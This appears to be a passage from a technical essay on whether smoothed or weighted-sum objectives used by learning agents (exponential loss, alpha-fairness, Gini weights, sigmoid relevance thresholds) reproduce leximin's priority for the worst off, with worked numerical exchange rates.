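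They also score each group by its total reward rather than its average, which matters when groups differ in size. To bring a neighbourhood of 10 people level with one of 1,000, the agent must give each person in the smaller neighbourhood 100 times as much as each person in the larger one. In the simulated network, the middle group contained a single node, and the agent similarly had to spend an unusually large share of its time there. An intersection of groups can never have a higher total than any of those groups, so the regulator will tend to select the narrowest groups it is allowed to consider.

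Using group averages removes the effect of group size. These methods limit aggregation between groups, but they still aggregate welfare within each group, as the leximin agent did when it compared group averages. If group g has n members and weight w, each member's welfare has weight w/n in the learner's objective. The regulator can change w, but that changes every member's weight equally. A one-unit gain to one member therefore always offsets a one-unit loss to another, however badly off either is.

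MaxMin-RLHF averages members' preferences to get a cluster's preference, and averages over prompts to get the cluster's reward. Training for the worst-off cluster can therefore favour a change to the model's dieting advice that slightly helps most of the cluster but badly harms one member who is recovering from an eating disorder. Park and colleagues' junction also combines individual outcomes before comparing groups. Its four objectives are the total waiting times on four roads, so a driver alone on the quiet road could wait through many cycles without making that road the worst.

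Making every person a separate group would remove the sum, as it does for Matsui's four hunters, but the learner would then need enough data about each person. In Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee, the error for a group shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of its members who have answered. For four responses, five groups and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives no useful limit until about 2,400 of a group's members have answered. This is the worst case, and their experiments suggest that the algorithm does well with less. But each user supplies only one comparison, so the system would have just that comparison to learn from for a group of one.

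## Smoothed and approximate rules that become weighted sums

Most learning algorithms improve an agent's score in small steps. The lowest welfare level is an awkward score for this purpose, because at any moment it depends on only one person. Engineers therefore often replace it with a smooth formula that counts everyone but gives much more weight to people who are worse off. One example is the *exponential loss*, which the agent makes as small as possible:

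e^(−cx₁) + e^(−cx₂) + … + e^(−cxₙ).

Here xᵢ is person i's welfare, and a larger c favours the worse off more strongly.

Raising one person from 1 to 2 lowers the loss by e^(−c)(1 − e^(−c)). Raising one person from 5 to 6 lowers it by e^(−5c)(1 − e^(−c)), which is smaller by a factor of e^(4c). The agent therefore prefers raising people from 5 to 6 once more than e^(4c) of them would benefit. That takes 55 people if c is 1 and about 485 million if c is 5. The rule has a finite exchange rate for every c, but an engineer who tested this choice at c = 5 with a few hundred people would always see the agent help the worst-off person.

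A large c does limit how much the worst-off person can lose. The agent never chooses an option whose lowest level is more than (ln n)/c below the highest minimum available, because the worst-off person's term alone would exceed the total loss under the maximin option. With a million people and c = 100, this limit is about 0.14 units. Repeated decisions also can't push the lowest level down without limit, as they can with a tolerance band. Each decision must lower the same total loss, so the lowest level can never end up more than (ln n)/c below where it started.

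### Alpha-fairness and Gini weights

*Alpha-fairness*, which network engineers use to share bandwidth, maximizes the sum of x^(1−α)/(1−α), or the sum of log x when α is 1. This objective is the plain sum when α is 0 and approaches maximin as α grows.

*Generalized Gini* rules weight people's levels by rank, as the geometric Gini rule does, but allow any weights that fall from the worst off to the best off. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, adapt three standard learning algorithms to this objective. They point out that the rule's value is the lowest weighted sum possible when the same weights can be assigned to people in any order. So in the game between a learner and a regulator, the regulator could only reorder a fixed set of weights, whereas under maximin it can put all the weight on one person.

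*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) explains that if each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before it, the ranking approaches leximin as that fraction shrinks to 0. *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams* gives a similar result for infinite sequences of generations.

The table shows how many people must rise from 5 to 6 to outweigh one person's rise from 1 to 2.

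| Rule | Setting | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | | 2 |
| Alpha-fairness | α = 1 | 4 |
| Alpha-fairness | α = 2 | 16 |
| Alpha-fairness | α = 5 | 1,132 |
| Exponential loss | c = 1 | 55 |
| Exponential loss | c = 5 | About 485 million |
| Gini weights | Each 0.6 times the one before | 3 |
| Gini weights | Each half the one before | No number |
| Leximin | | No number |

Alpha-fairness depends on ratios between levels, so it needs a meaningful zero. If we add 100 to every level, the number for α = 5 falls from 1,132 to 2. The exponential loss depends on differences, so adding 100 to every level changes nothing. But halving the unit of welfare raises the number for c = 1 from 55 to 2,981. Neither change affects leximin's verdict.

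Under alpha-fairness with α of 1 or more, the score falls without limit as someone's welfare approaches 0, so no number of gains can outweigh a fall from 1 to exactly 0. But if α is 1 and the person falls to 0.001 instead, gains to 38 people would outweigh the loss.

Gini weights can prevent many small gains from adding up to outweigh a large loss to the worst-off person if the total of the weights stays bounded as the population grows. This is the case under the geometric Gini rule, where each weight is half the one before. If the weights are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their total grows slowly but without limit. It then takes 33,616 people gaining 0.1 units each to outweigh a loss of 1 unit to the worst-off person, assuming that nobody's rank changes.

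So softening leximin doesn't always let many small gains outweigh a loss to the worst-off person. The geometric Gini rule gives up her absolute priority, since it allows her to lose 1 unit if the next person gains more than 2, but no number of people gaining 1 unit each can outweigh that loss. Its drawback is that duplicating the whole population can reverse its ranking of two outcomes. The ordinary Gini index avoids this by basing each weight on a person's rank as a share of the population, but it lets enough small gains outweigh her loss. With 1,000 people, her weight is 1,999 and the others' weights total 998,001, so gains of just over 0.002 units each outweigh her loss of 1.

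### An exact sum for a fixed population

As noted earlier, a sum can match leximin when welfare comes in whole levels and the population is small enough. For n people, a base of n + 1 is sufficient, so the agent minimizes

S(u) = (n + 1)^(−u₁) + … + (n + 1)^(−uₙ).

To prove this, suppose leximin ranks u above v. Sort both vectors from lowest to highest, and let j be the first position where they differ.

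1. The terms before position j are the same in both sums, so they cancel.
2. At position j, v has some level k, which adds (n + 1)^(−k) to S(v).
3. From position j onwards, every entry of u is at least k + 1, so each adds at most (n + 1)^(−k−1) to S(u).
4. There are at most n of these entries, so together they add at most n/(n + 1) times (n + 1)^(−k). This is less than v's term at position j alone.

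Therefore S(u) is smaller than S(v). If the sorted vectors are identical, the sums are equal, so the two rankings always agree.

The earlier choice between (2, 3, 3, 3) and (1, 9, 9, 9) involves four people, so the base is 5. The sums are 0.064 and about 0.2, and the agent chooses the option with the smaller sum, (2, 3, 3, 3), as leximin does. But a base of 5 works only for small populations. If 21 people, rather than three, would be at 3 under the first option and at 9 under the second, the agent chooses the second.

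This sum is the exponential loss with c = ln(n + 1). If welfare is measured in whole levels, c = 5 ranks outcomes exactly as leximin does for up to 147 people, and c = 23 is enough for eight billion. If the agent measures welfare in hundredths of a level, c must be 100 times as large.

For a fixed population, a rule can therefore add numbers up without aggregating in the moral sense. Leximin corresponds to a different sum for each population size, with a larger base for larger populations, while an aggregative rule uses the same formula for every size.

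The exact match also requires exact optimization. Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023), in *Leximin Approximation*, note that a score based on rank weights can represent leximin when welfare levels differ by some minimum amount, but that it is unclear what an approximate maximum of such a score would guarantee. For example, suppose the sum above covers 1,000 people, one of whom is stuck at 0. Her term is 1, and each person at level 1 adds about 0.001. An optimizer that gets within 1 per cent of the lowest possible sum could needlessly leave ten people at level 1.

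Rounding causes a further problem because ordinary software stores only about 16 significant digits. With a base of 1,001, someone six levels above the worst-off person adds a billionth of a billionth as much to the sum. If the worst-off person can't be helped, the computed sum may not change when that other person gains, and the program would then waste the benefit, as maximin does. Exact arithmetic would prevent this, but sorting the levels and comparing them directly is simpler.

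### When a larger c leads to leximin

If welfare can take any value, no fixed c matches leximin, but the agent's choice may still approach the leximin solution as c grows. Abernethy and colleagues show that this depends on a property they call *lexicographic stability*. Suppose the agent uses the iterative method described earlier but lets each step stop within ε of its best value. A set of options is lexicographically stable if the result approaches the leximin solution as ε goes to zero. They prove that for any stable set, minimizing the exponential loss approaches leximin as c grows, provided the optimizer's error shrinks fast enough.

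Every convex polytope is stable, but a convex set with curved sides may not be. In one of their examples, described here with three people, Ana's level can be anywhere from −1 to 0, and Ben's and Cleo's from 0 to 1. The square of Ben's level can't exceed Ana's shortfall from 0 times Cleo's shortfall from 1. Ben can therefore gain only if Ana loses, and the leximin solution gives Ana 0, Ben 0 and Cleo 1.

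With ε = 0.01, the iterative method may instead return (−0.0001, 0.005, 0.75). Ana is within 0.01 of her highest possible level. Given Ana's level, Ben could reach at most 0.01, so he is also within 0.01 of his highest possible level. Cleo then can't rise above 0.75. A smaller ε moves Ana and Ben closer to 0 but can still leave Cleo at 0.75.

The exponential loss leads even further from leximin here. At c = 100, it is lowest near (−0.0008, 0.027, 0.07), and as c grows, Cleo's level approaches 0 instead of 1. Near the leximin solution, Ben's possible gain is proportional to the square root of Ana's loss. So a loss to Ana that is too small to affect the score much allows Ben a much larger gain, which the rule puts ahead of Cleo's level because Ben is worse off than she is. A feasible set with flat sides prevents this, because each unit Ana gives up can then add at most a fixed number of units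 to someone else's level.

Another of their examples shows that the exponential rule still adds up small gains when c is larger. The example has at least eight people and a set of options made of two line segments. Under the leximin solution, one person is at 1 and everyone else is at 0. With eight people and c = 100, the exponential rule ranks the leximin solution below an option that lowers one person from 0 to −0.01, raises six others from 0 to 0.005, and lowers the last person from 1 to 0.5. With c = 1,000, the changes to the first seven people are a tenth as large, but the six small gains still outweigh one loss twice the size of each.

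Even for stable sets, some positions approach their leximin levels much faster than others. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the two lowest levels are never more than about (ln n)/c below their leximin values, but that the others can be arbitrarily far below theirs. Suppose the agent can choose (0.001, 0.001, 1), (0, 2/3, 2/3) or any mixture of the two. Leximin selects the first. The exponential rule selects the second until c reaches about 8.7, so the highest of the three levels is 2/3 instead of 1. Replacing 0.001 with a smaller number raises the c at which the rule stops selecting the second, so no single c is large enough for every such set.

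Allowing a slightly lower minimum never rules out the leximin solution, so the agent can always do at least as well at the second-lowest level, apart from the small error. The third-lowest level has no such guarantee, because the agent may have raised the second-lowest above its leximin value at the third's expense. This isn't obviously a fault, since in the example the worst-off person loses 0.001 and the next person gains about 0.67, a trade that critics of absolute priority would probably welcome.

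The same result helps with the game between a learner and a regulator. If the regulator updates the weights at a constant learning rate, the game can fail to reach the leximin solution. With a rate of c/t in round t, the game minimizes the exponential loss, so it approaches leximin whenever minimizing that loss does.

### Computing leximin with a program that maximizes sums

Approximate solvers can also make the usual leximin algorithm fail. The algorithm holds each person's level constant once it can't rise further. In an example from Hartman and colleagues (2023), two people divide one unit. If the solver returns 0.49 each instead of 0.5, either person could still reach 0.51 without lowering the other below 0.49. The algorithm then has nobody's level to hold constant and may never finish.

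*Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent allowed to use lotteries can compute leximin with any program that maximizes weighted sums of welfare.

1. Maximize the sums of the lowest expected levels in turn, as Ogryczak and Śliwiński do.
2. At each stage, guess a target and test whether some lottery reaches it. Raise the guess if one does, and lower it if none does.
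3. To test a target, search for weights on people that show it to be impossible. Weights do this if even the option with the largest weighted sum falls short of the target.
4. Use the weighted-sum program to find that option for each set of weights.

Suppose an event has four places, and groups of three, two and two people will each come only if all their members can. The organisers can admit either the large group or both small ones. They first ask whether every group can have a 60 per cent chance. They test this by putting a weight of 0.5 on the large group, 0.5 on one small group and 0 on the other. Either choice has a weighted sum of 0.5, so no lottery can give every group a chance above 50 per cent. A coin toss between the two choices gives each group a 50 per cent chance.

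The method calls the weighted-sum program only a moderate number of times and preserves the quality of that program's approximation. For example, if the program always achieves at least 90 per cent of the largest weighted sum, the final lottery is at least as good, by leximin, as giving everyone 90 per cent of what they would expect under the best lottery.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If the best lottery gives (1, 2, 3), then (0.91, 0.91, 0.91) meets the 90 per cent standard, because its lowest entry is above 0.9 and leximin stops at the first difference. The 2023 definition rejects it, because (1, 2, 3) has a lowest level at least as high and a much higher second-lowest level. But the earlier method needs an approximate solver for the sums of lowest levels, which is harder to build, and it loses some accuracy, so a factor of 0.9 becomes about 0.89.

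Lotteries make the problem easier partly because the agent no longer has to give anyone a good outcome. In the earlier example, two people value five items alike, at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Instead of searching for an even split, the agent can toss a coin for the whole pile. This gives each person an expected 15, which no lottery can improve on for both, so it satisfies leximin on expected welfare even though one person gets nothing. The weighted-sum program only has to give every item to the person with the larger weight.

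The method also assumes that nobody's welfare is negative and that the agent can leave everyone at 0. Hartman and colleagues don't know whether it can be adapted to choices about harms, which are the usual cases in the moral debate.

### Whether a sum inside the calculation is aggregation

Someone who thinks that such a program doesn't aggregate can point to where the weights come from. The program finds them by searching for what is possible, and the designer doesn't set them to reflect how much Ana's welfare matters compared with Ben's. In the earlier example, the agent could give Ana and Ben (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1), and the maximin weights were 0.5 each. If it can also give them (1.4, 10), the best mixture gives each of them about 2.59, and Ana's weight rises to 0.86. If the weight measured the moral importance of a unit of welfare for Ana, a new option shouldn't change it.

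When lotteries are allowed, every efficient combination of expected welfare maximizes some weighted sum. If that were enough to make a rule aggregative, every efficient rule, including leximin, would count.

The opposing argument is that respect for separate persons concerns the agent's reasons as well as its verdicts. An agent that minimizes the sum of (n + 1)^(−x) adds together the losses of everyone who would do worse, and acts against them because the total is too small. It would have acted differently if the designer had picked a smaller base. One of the losers could complain that the agent treated her loss as part of a total, even if the agent's choice happened to favour the worst-off person.

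This complaint seems weak if the match with leximin is exact. The agent can truthfully tell the loser that someone else would otherwise have been worse off than she is, and it would have made the same choice by sorting. The complaint is stronger when the match depends on conditions that may fail. An agent that acts on temporary weights during training, or keeps old weights after its options change, imposes losses that leximin wouldn't allow. The exchange-rate test should therefore apply to the choices that actually affect people, including those the agent makes while learning.

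### Softening ARC's cut-off

ARC's relevance test is all or nothing. An engineer who needs a smooth rule might instead multiply each claim of strength s by a sigmoid that depends on the strongest competing claim S and the relevance threshold t,

1 / (1 + e^(−k(s/S − t))),

which rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around the threshold. A larger k makes the rise steeper, but the weight is never exactly 0.

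Mann distinguishes outweighed reasons from "disabled" ones. If a death outweighs a headache, the headache still has some weight, so enough headaches could outweigh the death. If the death disables the headache as a reason, the headache has no weight in that choice. Under the sigmoid, every reason that would have been disabled keeps some weight and is only outweighed.

*Risks and weak aggregation* (Walen 2020) offers a different way to avoid the jump at the threshold. As Mann describes the proposal, a claim's weight declines gradually as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim widens, and reaches zero at the threshold. A headache might then count for less against the loss of a finger than against the loss of a fingertip, and for nothing against a death.

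The table shows how many claims it takes to outweigh a death with a strength of 100 when the threshold is one third. For the last column, we assume the weight falls linearly from 1 for equal claims to 0 at the threshold.

| Strength of each weaker claim | ARC | Sigmoid, k = 50 | Weight fading to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 3 | 26 |
| 34 | 3 | 6 | 295 |
| 33 | No number | 7 | No number |
| 15 | No number | About 64,000 | No number |

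With the sigmoid, a small change in strength around the threshold makes little difference, but about 64,000 mild impairments now outweigh a death. Doubling k raises that number to about 600 million, which is still finite. With the fading weight, the number of claims needed to outweigh a death rises without limit as their strength approaches the threshold from above, so there is no jump at the threshold, and claims below it have no weight, however many there are. The straight-line weight changes one of ARC's main verdicts, because ten severe impairments no longer outweigh a death. A designer could keep that verdict by making the weight rise more steeply, so that it reaches 1 at a ratio of 0.4.

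Measurement error can smooth a cut-off that the engineer left sharp. Suppose many people have claims of 30, which are irrelevant to a death, but the agent's estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 5. About a quarter of these claims will appear to pass the threshold. On average, 11 people with claims of 30 are then enough to outweigh a death under ARC, and about 230 under the fading weight. The fading weight is less sensitive to these errors because claims that pass by a small margin count for little, but it still has a finite exchange rate unless the errors are always smaller than the gap between the claim and the threshold.

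An agent could avoid such errors by assigning the same claim strength to everyone with a given medical condition, instead of estimating each person's claim separately. It would then count either every case of mild impairment against a death or none of them. But a single mistake about a condition would affect everyone who has it. If that mistake put the condition above the threshold, the agent would let people die whenever enough others had it.
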